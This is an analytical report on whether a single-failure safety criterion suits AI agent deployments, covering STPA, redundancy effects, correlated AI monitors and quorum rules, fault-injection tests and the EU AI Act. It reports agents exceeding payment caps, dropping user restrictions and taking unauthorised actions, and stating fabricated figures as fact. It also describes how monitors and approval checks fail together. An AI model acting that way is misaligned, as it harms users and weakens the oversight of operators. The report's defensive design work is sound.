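A single-failure analysis assumes that one component fails, so it can overlook harm that occurs while every component does its job. For example, Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a customer service department in which five agents, in roles such as support, billing and retention, dealt in turn with the same customer. Each agent could pay compensation up to its own limit, and company policy capped the total. If the cap were $40, three agents could each make a permitted payment of $20 and together exceed it. Across ten models, the total payments exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs.

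No number of monitors checking each payment against the agent's own limit would have prevented this. *Permitted but Unauthorized* (2026) cites a proof by Pandey and colleagues that valid permission for each action does not guarantee valid permission for all of them together. Some violations are invisible to any monitor that sees only part of the activity and never raises a false alarm.

The agents could have looked up the customer's earlier payments, and they did so less often when they were under more pressure to perform. A missed lookup counts as a component failure only if somebody had specified that the agent must do one.

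### Accidents in which every part works

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that reliability and safety are different properties, because parts that each meet their specification can still interact dangerously. One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in 1999. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that the sensors registered the jolt of the legs unfolding as a touchdown, so the software shut down the engines while the lander was still well above the ground. The legs and sensors behaved normally, and the software followed its written requirements, which did not mention the jolt. A backup computer built to the same requirements would have shut down the engines too.

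Pan and colleagues describe a similar possibility with AI. A maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician follows it, although no component appears to have failed in isolation. Some causes are also hard to list as components. According to the Nautilus Institute's *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War*, investigations of the Columbia shuttle, Deepwater Horizon and Fukushima accidents found that social and organisational factors were at least as important as technical ones.

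The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the Three Mile Island accident. The accidents he describes usually do involve failures, but small ones that combine in ways nobody expected. He thought such accidents were inevitable in systems that have both interactive complexity and tight coupling. Interactive complexity means that parts can affect each other in unforeseen ways, and tight coupling means that one event quickly leads to the next, with little time to intervene. *Book Review*, an Ohio University page about the book, explains that these unforeseen interactions can also disable supposedly redundant subsystems.

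Many agent deployments have both properties, since agents exchange free text and can act on it within seconds. Other researchers have disputed that accidents are inevitable, pointing to aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which are complex but have good safety records. Neither side offers a way to measure whether a company's deployment is too complex. But Perrow's theory supports loosening the coupling, as Railway did when it delayed deletions by 48 hours.

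### Examining a stop command with STPA

Leveson developed Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find dangerous interactions before an accident. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. Next, the analyst draws a diagram of who controls what, showing the commands each controller gives and the feedback it receives. The analyst then asks how each command could be unsafe, works out what could cause that, and writes requirements to prevent it.

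In STPA, a command can be unsafe in four ways. The table shows each of them for the electricity operator's command to stop its software agent.

| How the command can be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it is needed | The engineer receives no alert and leaves the agent running |
| Somebody gives it when it would cause harm | The agent stops halfway through an update and leaves a control computer with mismatched software |
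| It comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | The agent has already changed twenty substations |
| It ends too soon | An engineer restarts the agent before removing the false notice that misled it |

A command can come too late without any component failing. Suppose the monitor reviews the agent's actions every 30 minutes, the engineer needs 10 minutes to get permission to stop the agent, and the agent updates one substation every two minutes. In the worst case, the agent changes 20 substations before it stops, even though the monitor ran on schedule, the engineer followed the procedure, and the stop button worked immediately.

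The analysis leads to a requirement on the delays as a whole:

$$t_{\text{detect}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{stop}} < t_{\text{harm}}.$$

If customers would lose power once the agent had changed three substations, the operator would have less than six minutes to stop the agent. The operator could monitor and decide faster, or make the agent work more slowly. A second monitor on the same schedule would not help.

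### How control could erode without a failure

Carlucci and colleagues used STPA to study loss of control at a typical AI developer. They rejected fault trees and similar methods because these trace accidents to failed parts and assume an identifiable trigger. One of their main examples is a stop command that comes too late. They also note that Anthropic and OpenAI say they monitor internal agents after a session ends. A warning may therefore arrive after engineers have already accepted the agent's code.

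They then applied the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), which examines how normal variation in people's work can add up to a dangerous result. In one pattern, exceptions to permissions accumulate, staff remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, and review requirements stay the same while the volume of code grows. Each decision is reasonable, but the same pressures cause all of them, so the safeguards weaken together. In another pattern, agents gradually write more of the code and tests that people use to judge what is normal. Any systematic bias in the agents then becomes part of the tests that should catch it.

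The researchers also looked for gaps in published safety frameworks and found a named role with authority to expand a deployment but no equivalent role with authority to restrict it. Companies may have assigned that authority internally without saying so publicly.

These patterns are plausible, but Carlucci and colleagues did not confirm that any of them occur in practice. FRAM also assumes that nobody is deliberately trying to defeat the controls, so it would have to be combined with other methods if an agent might be compromised. The study listed possible hazards without ranking them, which gives a regulator less to enforce than a test that a company passes or fails.

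### How redundancy can backfire

The criterion encourages companies to add safeguards, which can create new interactions. In 1966, a metal plate that designers had added to the Fermi 1 reactor near Detroit as a safety measure came loose and blocked coolant, melting some of the fuel. Sagan (2004) warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding guards to nuclear sites after the September 11 attacks could similarly make them less secure.

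Part of the argument is that each extra component can bring its own way to disable the others. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces Sagan's example of aircraft engines, which assumes that 40% of engine failures also destroy all the other engines, perhaps by starting a fire. If each of $n$ engines fails with probability $p$, the probability of losing them all is

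$$1-(1-0.4p)^n + (0.6p)^n.$$

With $p$ at 1%, this is 1% for one engine, about 0.8% for two and about 1.2% for three. The beta-factor calculation leaves out this effect because it assumes that adding components doesn't change the probability of the shared cause. In an AI deployment, a new monitor with its own key to the control computers would be like a third engine.

Sagan's second concern was shirking, in which people check less carefully because they expect others to catch mistakes. Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, suspects that shirking contributed to the crash of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, yet the crash was apparently caused by switches installed upside down. Norman adds that dedicated workers often bypass safeguards that get in the way of their jobs. Users of AI agents do the same when they turn off approval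 requests.

The third concern was overcompensation, or taking more risk because a backup exists. Sagan's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in unusually cold weather in 1986. Four senior managers at the company that made the booster rockets had supported a delay but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them that a critical joint had a second seal. The cold affected both seals, and the shuttle was destroyed. Other accounts emphasize pressure to launch or NASA's routine acceptance of risk.

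These effects are plausible, but their size is uncertain. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied to Sagan that no public data on their size existed and that his result depended heavily on one assumption. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75% effective and each extra guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so the force is most effective with two guards and useless with six. If each extra guard instead multiplies everyone's effectiveness by 0.85, the force reaches about 92% with five guards and then declines slowly. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, later found support for two of Sagan's three concerns in a simulation, but those results also depend on the simulation's assumptions. Bunn suggested measuring the effects in mock attacks, and a company could do the same whenever it adds a monitor.

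### Do agents in a team check less?

According to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Aligning AI Teams* by giving the same software tasks to single agents and to teams. Each team had a project manager and eight coders, all running on the same model as the single agent.

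One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. It could not do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost. The researchers typically ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, a news recommender that had to avoid misinformation, the gap was only 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 points for the other models. A company therefore can't rely on tests of a single agent, or of a team on one task, to predict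 what a team will do on another task.

Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and to try to fix any harmful results they found. Across the models, single agents scored about 24 points higher than teams on the sepsis task. After the researchers accounted for whether any agent had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the difference fell to about 4 points. The same behaviours explained the news task results less well.

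Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even with instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable solution combined a safety lead with a safety specification that the manager shared with the whole team. The safety lead was a coder who was responsible for the whole program and could change any part of it. Extra reviewers helped less than making one agent responsible, which is close to what Sagan's shirking argument would predict. But if the safety lead fails, the team may go back to checking too little, so a single-failure analysis should include failure of the lead.

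The study covered only Anthropic's models, and another AI model read the transcripts to judge what the agents had done. The scores also partly reflect how the agents chose to balance safety against cost, so they don't measure how often a team would break a clear safety rule.

### When each user has a separate agent

Agents that work for different people may not share a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared one coordinator serving several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. The 77 scenarios covered four settings: a shared computing budget, a clinic's calendar, a group order or booking, and a queue for merging software changes. Teams produced worse group outcomes in all four.

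In the budget setting, agents decided which researchers' jobs to run overnight. With Claude Opus 5, teams that could exchange messages completed work worth 30% of the best possible total, compared with 64% for the coordinator. Many agents in larger teams did nothing. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

The group orders show how an interaction can go wrong even when the communication channel works. One user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the runs in which a team completed an order or booking, the agent that completed it already had the request or had been sent it by another agent. But the request was in that agent's working context in only 47% to 67% of those runs, because agents often acted before reading their messages.

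The researchers then reran Opus 5 teams' failed attempts with a rule that blocked checkout until the agent had read all its messages. The teams honoured the request in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% when nothing was changed and 47% when one agent was in charge of checkout. A leader did help in the budget setting, so the right solution depends on what is going wrong.

Separate agents can outperform a coordinator. In the clinic scenario, better instructions raised the success rate of Opus 5 teams from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the coordinator. A coordinator would also be a single point of failure. The researchers designed their scenarios to create competition for resources, so the results are better evidence of how coordination can fail than of how often such failures would cause serious harm.

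### Restrictions that disappear as agents delegate

Agents can also lose a user's restrictions as they delegate work. In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this with 600 office tasks and no attacker. Each task included work to do and actions the user had reserved for later approval. For example, an agent might have to draft a referral letter but not fax it, although it had the tools for both.

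| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| One agent | 0.4% |
| Agents without a supervisor | 0.7% |
| One level of supervision | 2.7% |
| Three levels of supervision | 19.8% |

These are averages over five models, but GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at or below 1.5% in every arrangement. Going from one level to three also raised the share of tasks completed by 4.6 percentage points, so a company that measured only completion would prefer the riskier design. Because deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and tool calls, the experiment can't isolate the effect of depth.

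More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handoff, when the lead agent restated the task. Whether this led to an unauthorised action depended on the agents that received the instructions. Across the hierarchies, teams using only GPT-5.6 Sol took unauthorised actions in 1.0% of tasks, and teams using only the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano did so in about 9%. When Sol led and Nano did the work, the rate rose to 24.9%, which testing the two models separately would not have revealed.

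Checking each action against the user's original request, which a separate program stored outside the chain of agents, reduced unauthorised actions for every model set-up. It lowered task completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. Passing a list of permissions from agent to agent prevented all unauthorised actions but blocked up to 54.5% of the tool calls the agents needed.

### Is a single-failure test still a useful minimum?

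Leveson is right that removing components one at a time can't establish that a deployment is safe. Supporters of the criterion can reply that it is only a minimum. It finds particular weaknesses, such as the electricity operator's shared service account, and its results are clear. An operator with such a weakness has a serious problem however well its agents work together.

The criterion can also be used alongside an interaction analysis. An analyst can use STPA to identify the limits that matter, such as stopping the agent within six minutes, and then check whether the deployment stays within them when everything works and when each component fails in turn. Grid operators do something similar, because a grid has to be within its limits both before and after the loss of any element.

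| Problem | Would assuming one failure reveal it? | What else could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted payments exceed a shared cap | No | Running the whole workflow with everything working |
| A stop command comes too late | No | Adding up the delays |
| A lead agent drops a restriction | Yes, if the analyst counts the omission as a failure | Comparing actions with the original request |
| Agents leave the testing to each other | Probably not | Testing the whole team |
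| Safeguards weaken together over months | Only if the analyst considers their shared cause | Tracking exceptions, delays and detection rates |

The reply is less convincing for interactions that nobody has thought of, because even a thorough test with everything working covers only the situations the company tries. When Ma and colleagues had AI agents repair five faulty workflows, the original problems recurred in only 3 of 100 new runs, but an AI auditor reported 30 other findings. Calling every harmful interaction a component failure, for example by saying that the compensation policy "failed", might save the criterion, but would make it almost useless as a design rule, since an analyst could often name the failed component only after the accident.

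Passing the test can also increase risk if a company adds poorly designed safeguards or gives its agents more freedom because they have a backup. The company should repeat the interaction analysis after adding a safeguard, and should not expand the agents' access just because the deployment has passed.

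## How could the criterion be worded and tested for AI agents?

A rule for AI agents could copy the reactor designers' test and require each safety function to survive the loss of any one component. But several of the most serious weaknesses in agent deployments let a single cause, such as a false document or a stolen key, disable many components at once. There are four main ways to word the rule, and the choice determines whether a company has to prepare for such causes.

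| Rule | What each safety function must do | Best case | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component rule | Survive the failure of any one component and whatever that failure sets off | A quick first check that needs only a list of parts | Two copies of one model count as backups for each other |
| Shared-cause rule | Survive any one credible cause, whatever it disables | Deployments whose safeguards share models, documents, accounts or staff | It misses any cause that nobody has listed |
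| Latent-failure rule | Survive any one credible cause while one safeguard is already broken without anyone knowing | Safeguards that staff rarely use, such as rollback | It usually needs a third layer of protection and many more tests |
| Probability target | Fail less often than a stated rate | Frequent errors that a company can count | Hardly anyone has the data for rare catastrophes |

Suppose a company protects its customer records with two monitors that are copies of one model, and either can block a deletion. This setup satisfies the component rule, because one monitor keeps working if the other crashes. It fails the shared-cause rule, because one misleading document could lead both copies to approve a harmful deletion. Adding a backup that the agent can't reach would satisfy the shared-cause rule. But if nobody has ever tried to restore that backup, the deployment still fails the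 latent-failure rule, because the backup may be unusable.

The shared-cause rule seems the best general choice, with the latent-failure rule added where a failure could kill people or cut off essential services. With eight causes and five safeguards that could be broken unnoticed, adding the latent-failure rule means an analyst must examine 40 combinations instead of eight. Frequent checks reduce this work. A monitor that receives a harmful test command every morning can't stay broken unnoticed for much more than a day. Aviation's rule on latent failures similarly focuses on those that can stay hidden for more than one flight.

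### The case for a probability target

A yes-or-no rule can favour the worse of two designs. Suppose one deployment has a single safeguard that fails once in a million uses, while another has two independent safeguards that each fail once in ten. Under the component rule, the first fails and the second passes, even though the second lets through 10,000 times as many harmful commands (one in 100, compared with one in a million).

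Probabilistic risk assessment avoids this by estimating how often each combination of failures occurs and adding up the estimates. It can include two or three unrelated failures at once, which the component and shared-cause rules leave out, and it shows where another safeguard would reduce the risk most.

The numbers needed to test the criterion are hard to get. Tunctürk and colleagues' method for studying majority voting needs test results for each agent, a record of the kinds of task the system receives, and a description of how the agents' failures combine. They had no usage record, so they assumed a mix of tasks. They estimated the vote's failure rate at between 1.2% and 5.0%, but the range widened to between 0.4% and 32.2% when they counted each chemical once, as a failure only if most of its readings failed. A regulator with a 1% target could not tell from the wider range whether the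 system met it. Bhardwaj and colleagues' method does not assume that failures are independent, but it too needs thousands of tests to measure rare failures.

Enforcement would also be harder. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards noted in its 2005 review of the proposal for reliability targets that somebody would first have to define what counts as failing to meet one. Suppose a monitor's target is to miss at most one harmful command in 1,000, and it misses one in its first week. That could be bad luck or a serious defect, and the regulator would need much more data to tell which.

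Rough probabilities are still useful for deciding which safeguard to improve first, because ranking safeguards takes less precision than proving that a deployment meets a target. They also work for everyday errors, such as wrong invoices, which happen often enough to be counted.

### Listing what can fail together

Computer scientists have a precise way to express the shared-cause rule. In *Byzantine quorum systems*, Malkhi and Reiter (1998) studied data copied across many servers, some of which an attacker might control. They start from a list of the groups of servers that could fail together, which they call a fail-prone system, whereas earlier work often assumed a fixed limit on the number of failures. A group might consist of servers in the same place, under the same administrator, or with identical hardware and software. The method assumes that all servers faulty at any one time belong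 to a single listed group.

Someone reading the data accepts a value only if the servers that report it do not all belong to one listed group, which means at least one of those servers must be working correctly.

The same idea works for approving an agent's actions. Suppose a company has four checkers. A and B share a model, B and C share a database, and D stands alone. The list of fail-prone sets is

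$$\mathcal{F} = \{\{A,B\},\ \{B,C\},\ \{D\}\}.$$

If any two approvals are enough, a flaw in the model that A and B share could lead both to approve a harmful action, and the action would go ahead. Requiring three approvals prevents this, but then the company can't carry out a good action when the flaw makes A and B reject it, because only C and D are left to approve it.

The list gives a rule that avoids both faults. If $S$ is the set of checkers that approve, the action goes ahead only when

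$$S \not\subseteq F \quad \text{for every } F \in \mathcal{F},$$

which means that the approvers do not all lie in one listed set. Approval by A and B is not enough, and neither is approval by B and C. Approval by A and C is enough, because no listed cause affects both.

| Checkers that fail | Any two approve | Any three approve | Approvers not all in one listed set |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B, because of their model | Harmful actions can go ahead | Good actions can be blocked | Correct decision |
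| B and C, because of their database | Harmful actions can go ahead | Good actions can be blocked | Correct decision |
| D | Correct decision | Correct decision | Correct decision |

This works only if no two listed sets together contain every checker. Suppose D also used the database that B and C share. If A and B then approved an action while C and D rejected it, the model might have misled A and B about a harmful action, or the database might have misled C and D about a good one. The votes would be the same in both cases, so no rule for combining them could give the right answer in both, and the company would have to give D a different source of information. Malkhi and Reiter need a stricter condition, that no four listed sets together contain every server, partly because their data changes over time and a slow server looks the same as a dead one.

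*The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (He and Yu, 2026) applies a similar idea to AI reviewers by counting the smallest number of underlying faults that could affect enough reviewers to authorise an action. If an action needs three approvals out of five, and three reviewers rely on the same out-of-date data feed, the count is one. Adding reviewers doesn't raise the count unless the company also requires more approvals, because the original three can still authorise the action.

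The count also depends on how far back the analyst traces each source. Two reviewers that use separate interfaces require only one fault if both interfaces query the same database, but an analyst who stops at the interfaces would count two. Finding another shared cause can only lower the count or leave it unchanged, so a count may be high just because the analyst hasn't searched thoroughly.

He and Yu also ran a simulation in which an action needed two approvals out of three. When all three reviewers received the same corrupted evidence, they authorised about 97% of unsafe actions, whether they used one model or three. When one model reviewed three separate sources of evidence, the figure fell to 6.7%. These numbers follow from the failure probabilities He and Yu programmed in, and the comparison left out flaws in the shared model. The results therefore illustrate the argument but are not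 evidence about real models.

### Which causes are credible, and who has to prove it?

Everything now depends on the list of causes. If every imaginable cause counted, no deployment could pass, because one can always imagine an attacker who controls every computer at once. A reasonable rule would treat a cause as credible if at least one of these statements is true:

- It has happened in a comparable deployment.
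- Somebody has produced it in a test, for example by attacking the system.
- A person, program or supplier could bring it about with the access they already have.

Incident records help with the first of these. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, collected 57,240 public discussions about software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools. They used an AI model to sort the discussions and found nearly 15,000 failures. About 70% were explicit error messages, 13% were outputs that looked valid but were wrong, and 8% were requests that never received a reply. These records are a good basis for a list of ordinary tool failures, but they don't show how often each failure happens per use. People are also more likely to report a fault that persists than one that disappears by itself.

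Existing access should also count as evidence that a cause is credible, because incident records only cover causes that have already occurred. An administrator who can change both the gateway and the rollback system is a credible cause of losing both, even if everyone trusts that person, because they could make a mistake or someone could steal their password.

The company should bear the burden of proof for leaving out a cause, because it knows the deployment best and saves money if the exemption is granted. Two proposals for AI approval systems already use such defaults. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) treats failures of checkers that share a model, prompt or document collection as potentially highly correlated unless test data justify a lower estimate. He and Yu treat any unknown link between reviewers as a shared one.

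A technical barrier is usually better evidence for excluding a failure than a low estimate of its frequency. A company could show, for example, that two accounts share no permissions and that different people control them. If it relies on rarity instead, it should add up the frequencies of everything it excludes. Otherwise, it could dismiss 100 different causes because each happens only once in 10,000 years, although together they would happen about once a century. Another of the alternatives before the reactor committee in 2005 would have required plant operators to show that the combined frequency of all excluded accident sequences was small.

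Someone outside the team that runs the deployment should decide on exemptions. An exemption should lapse when a model, a tool or the known attack methods change, much as grid operators reclassify contingencies when a storm approaches.

This default is strict enough that some companies will find it cheaper to separate two components than to prove they are already separate. That is probably a good incentive when an agent can cause serious harm, but the default would be excessive for an agent that only drafts emails.

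### The electricity operator, cause by cause

The table applies the shared-cause rule to the electricity operator's original design, which has three checks, a gateway and a rollback system. The safety function is still to keep a harmful change from staying in place long enough to cut off customers.

| Cause | What it can defeat | What still protects customers | What to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the shared model | Planning model, reviewer, and approver who reads the model's summary | Rollback, if it is fast enough | Show the approver the real changes, using a separate program |
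| False vendor notice | Planning model, reviewer and approver | Rollback, if it is fast enough | Have the approver confirm the notice through another channel |
| Stolen key to the service account | All three checks and the saved software versions | Nothing | Use separate accounts, and make the control computers verify approvals |
| Intruder on Server 2 | Permission check, gateway and rollback | Nothing | Move rollback to another server, and make the control computers verify approvals |
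| Operations administrator's mistake or sabotage | Permission check, gateway and rollback | Nothing | Let no one person change both the gateway and rollback |
| Malicious update with the vendor's valid signature | All three checks, and possibly rollback | Possibly nothing | Install in stages, and keep a way to recover that doesn't use the vendor's software |
| Outage at the model supplier | Planning model and reviewer | Gateway, which refuses changes without a verdict | Nothing for safety, but staff need a manual way to install urgent fixes |

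Only the outage clearly passes. A false notice or a flaw in the model passes only if rollback is fast enough, which the operator can't count on if a bad setting could open circuit breakers within seconds.

The most important change is to verify approvals on the control computers themselves. Anyone who controls the service account or Server 2 can now write to them directly. Each control computer could instead refuse a new package unless it carries two digital signatures, one from the approver's own device and one from the permission check. The operator would keep the two signing keys on different machines managed by different staff. The gateway would then only deliver packages, so a fault in the gateway or a stolen service account could not install an unapproved change.

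These signatures would not help if a false notice persuaded the approver to sign, so the approver needs to see the actual settings and confirm the notice with the vendor. Even a careful approver will sometimes miss a dangerous setting, so the operator also needs the limit of one substation for the first day. The control computers should lift that limit only after an engineer outside the operations team has signed a release.

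The limit protects customers only if the grid can supply them without that first substation. N-1 doesn't guarantee this, because it covers the loss of one line or transformer and a substation may contain several. The operator would have to choose a substation whose complete loss would not cut anyone off, or reroute power around it before the installation.

With these changes, the deployment would survive most of the causes in the table and do fairly well under the latent-failure rule. If a false notice led to a harmful change and rollback turned out to be broken, the damage would stay at one substation. If the release check were broken instead, rollback would have to work quickly at many substations, so the operator should test both the release check and rollback regularly.

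A malicious update from the vendor is harder to contain. In the 2020 attack on the software company SolarWinds, attackers hid code in properly signed updates that stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation. Watching one substation for a day would not have revealed it. After the release, code like this could disable every substation at once. The operator could train staff to run the substations by hand, or keep some of them on different software. If neither is practical, the deployment doesn't meet the shared-cause rule, and after SolarWinds it would be hard to argue that the cause isn't credible. Engineers who install the vendor's updates themselves face the same risk, but an agent that installs updates faster leaves less time to notice a problem.

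### Testing with a worst-case stand-in

An analysis on paper finds only the connections that the analyst knows about. Fault injection, which means causing failures deliberately and watching what happens, can reveal others. It was already common for computer hardware and large online services. For an agent deployment, the test could follow four steps:

1. Choose one component or shared cause, and replace everything it can affect with stand-ins that do the most harm their access allows.
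2. Run the deployment on realistic work in a copy of its normal environment.
3. Check each safety function by inspecting the affected systems, because the agent's own report may be wrong.
4. Repeat the test after every update to a model or tool, and after changes to prompts or permissions.

Testers can imitate some failures simply, by replacing a monitor with a program that approves everything or by using the service account's key. A compromised planning model is harder to imitate because the test needs a skilled attacker, either a person or another AI model, who knows the safeguards and can make many attempts. Passing a test against a weak attacker is little evidence that the safeguards work.

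*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a tool that automates part of this procedure. The tool records a normal run, then repeats it with one tool response altered, replaying the other recorded responses wherever the agent makes the same requests. The developer can then add a fix and rerun the test with exactly the same fault. On the weakest of five agent set-ups, automatic retries raised the pass rate for one kind of tool error from 30% to 100%, but no fix helped much when a tool returned out-of-date information. The tool injects only one fault at a time, so it can't yet test what happens when a false document reaches several components by different routes.

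Testers also have to confirm that the fault occurred. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) scheduled a fault in 2,100 runs, but in 118 the agent never made the request that would have triggered it. In another 84 runs, the fault was supposed to remove part of a tool's answer but changed nothing. A company that counted such runs as passes would overestimate its agent's safety.

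An agent can fail a test because it ignores evidence or because it looks for evidence too late. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) injected faults such as cancelling a booking change while telling the agent that the change had succeeded. The agent could find this out by looking up the booking. In 44 runs, the agent relied on false information and evidence against it appeared at some point, but the evidence arrived before the agent first used the affected information in only 17 of these runs. The safeguard failed in either case, but the remedy differs. An agent that ignores evidence may need replacing, whereas one that looks too late may only need a program that forces it to check first.

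### What agents do when something around them breaks

The studies so far suggest that plausible but false information is more dangerous than an obvious breakdown. Rabanser and colleagues injected tool errors with a probability of 20% in tests of 15 models, and most of the models coped well. In the experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, each agent ended between 6% and 26% of its runs by stating a wrong answer as fact. The rate was 38% when a tool returned only part of the data and 15% when the system refused access to a file. One agent added up half the rows in a file and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. A test that only switches components off would miss this weakness.

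Messages between agents have the same problem. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied 15,882 runs in which a message was lost, delayed, damaged or otherwise disrupted. About 21% of the failures with complete records gave no immediate warning, and the share rose to 76% when part of a message was missing. Rearranging the agents so that later ones had another route to the evidence rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while changing the model rescued at most 4.5%. Recovering the evidence worked only while at least one route was unaffected. This supports the shared-cause rule, because a second route does not protect against a fault that reaches both.

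Iannillo and colleagues likewise found that the larger of two models was no better at tolerating faults. Realistic tool failures reduced the average task score by 60%, yet both models still finished more than 90% of their runs. Finishing a run is therefore poor evidence that an agent coped with a fault.

Other researchers are extending the range of faults. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes 6,814 runs, many of them with two flipped bits in one of the model's weights while the tools worked normally. *MA-Mesh* (2026) combines crashed agents, altered prompts and corrupted messages, which is closer to what the latent-failure rule requires. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) recommends planting known errors where one agent hands work to another, and suggests using STPA to choose the places.

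Most of these tests imitate accidents. AgentCheck includes some malicious instructions, but these are a much milder test than replacing a whole component with an attacker who adapts to the safeguards. The studies mostly measure whether agents complete tasks correctly, so a company would have to add its own checks for unauthorised access or irreversible actions.

### What a run of tests without failures can show

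Suppose a safeguard fails with probability $p$ each time, and a company tests it $n$ times. If the trials are independent, the probability of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

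After 300 trials without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%. One failure in those 300 trials would raise that upper limit to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only to cases like those in the test. Three hundred slightly different versions of one false vendor notice are not 300 independent trials, and none of them shows how the deployment would respond to a new kind of attack. After a model update, the company should start counting again unless it has good evidence that the earlier results still apply. Researchers have paid little attention to whether results stay valid over time, which was the main concern of only 14 of the 262 papers on testing agents that Mirto and colleagues reviewed.

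The electricity operator would need 2,100 runs to test each of the seven causes 300 times. Iannillo and colleagues' 1,350 runs took about 58 hours on consumer computers, plus 18 hours for an AI model to score the results. At that pace, testing would take the operator about five days after each update. If the limit were 0.1% instead of 1%, it would take about seven weeks, although more computers would shorten this.

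Fixed limits need far fewer trials, because engineers can inspect the program that enforces them. A few dozen tests may be enough to confirm that a control computer refuses packages without valid signatures. The operator can then spend most of its testing time on the safeguards that rely on judgement.

### Cost, delay and blocked work

Each safeguard takes time and computing power. In experiments by Kaynar and colleagues, a monitor that used a stronger model reduced false answers stated as fact from 17.3% of runs to 10.8%, and raised correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3%. The monitor made an average of 6.4 model calls per run, while the agent took about 11 steps. The extra computation may be worthwhile for an agent that controls substations, but not for one that sorts emails.

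A monitor can also block good work. In an early version, a model judged whether each answer was made up, and its 118 vetoes included 39 of correct answers and 46 of wrong ones. The researchers then used ordinary code for most of these checks, such as whether the figures in an answer appeared in any tool's output. They also let the agent revise a rejected answer once, so a mistaken veto did not have to end the task.

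A better approval rule can reduce the number of correct actions blocked without adding a checker. *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (Zanolini, 2026) tested AI monitors on payments and found that a rule counting separate sources of evidence blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule counting votes blocked 7.4% at the same level of safety.

Blocking an action can be unsafe. If the electricity operator's change fixes a flaw that attackers are already using, waiting a day leaves all the other substations exposed. The operator therefore needs an emergency procedure, perhaps one that lets two named people from different teams release a fix early. An attacker may try to use that procedure, so the operator has to include it in the analysis and test it like any other component.

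Giving the agent so much access will sometimes not be worthwhile. The operator could then let the agent prepare changes but give it no credentials for the control computers, so that engineers install the changes. This would be slower, but it would remove several of the causes in the table without adding another monitor.

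## Do current rules and company commitments require anything like it?

No general AI law or leading developer's safety policy appears to require an AI deployment to survive the failure of any one component. Some industry rules require this indirectly. For example, the FAA's ban on catastrophic single failures applies to an airliner's systems whether or not they contain AI. Nothing comparable seems to cover an agent that installs software for an electricity operator or works on a start-up's live database, although several laws and policies contain parts of the idea.

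### What the EU AI Act asks for

The AI Act, the European Union's main AI law, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, law enforcement or critical infrastructure. *Article 15* of the Act comes closest to a single-failure criterion. It requires these systems to be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" and adds that robustness "may be achieved through technical redundancy solutions", including backup or fail-safe plans. Redundancy is optional because of the "may", and "as possible" gives inspectors no clear threshold for deciding whether a system complies.

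The Act's introductory text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when it detects certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries. A stop button on the electricity operator's agent might qualify. But neither passage requires the button to keep working if the orchestration software fails.

Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to override and stop it, and that they be aware of the tendency to trust its output too much. Its closest equivalent to a single-failure rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example by their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This prevents one careless person from letting a false match through. But both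 people may be looking at the same misleading image, and the rule covers only this use of AI.

Neither article applies yet. A July 2026 amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives a start date of 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and machinery, according to the National Law Review.

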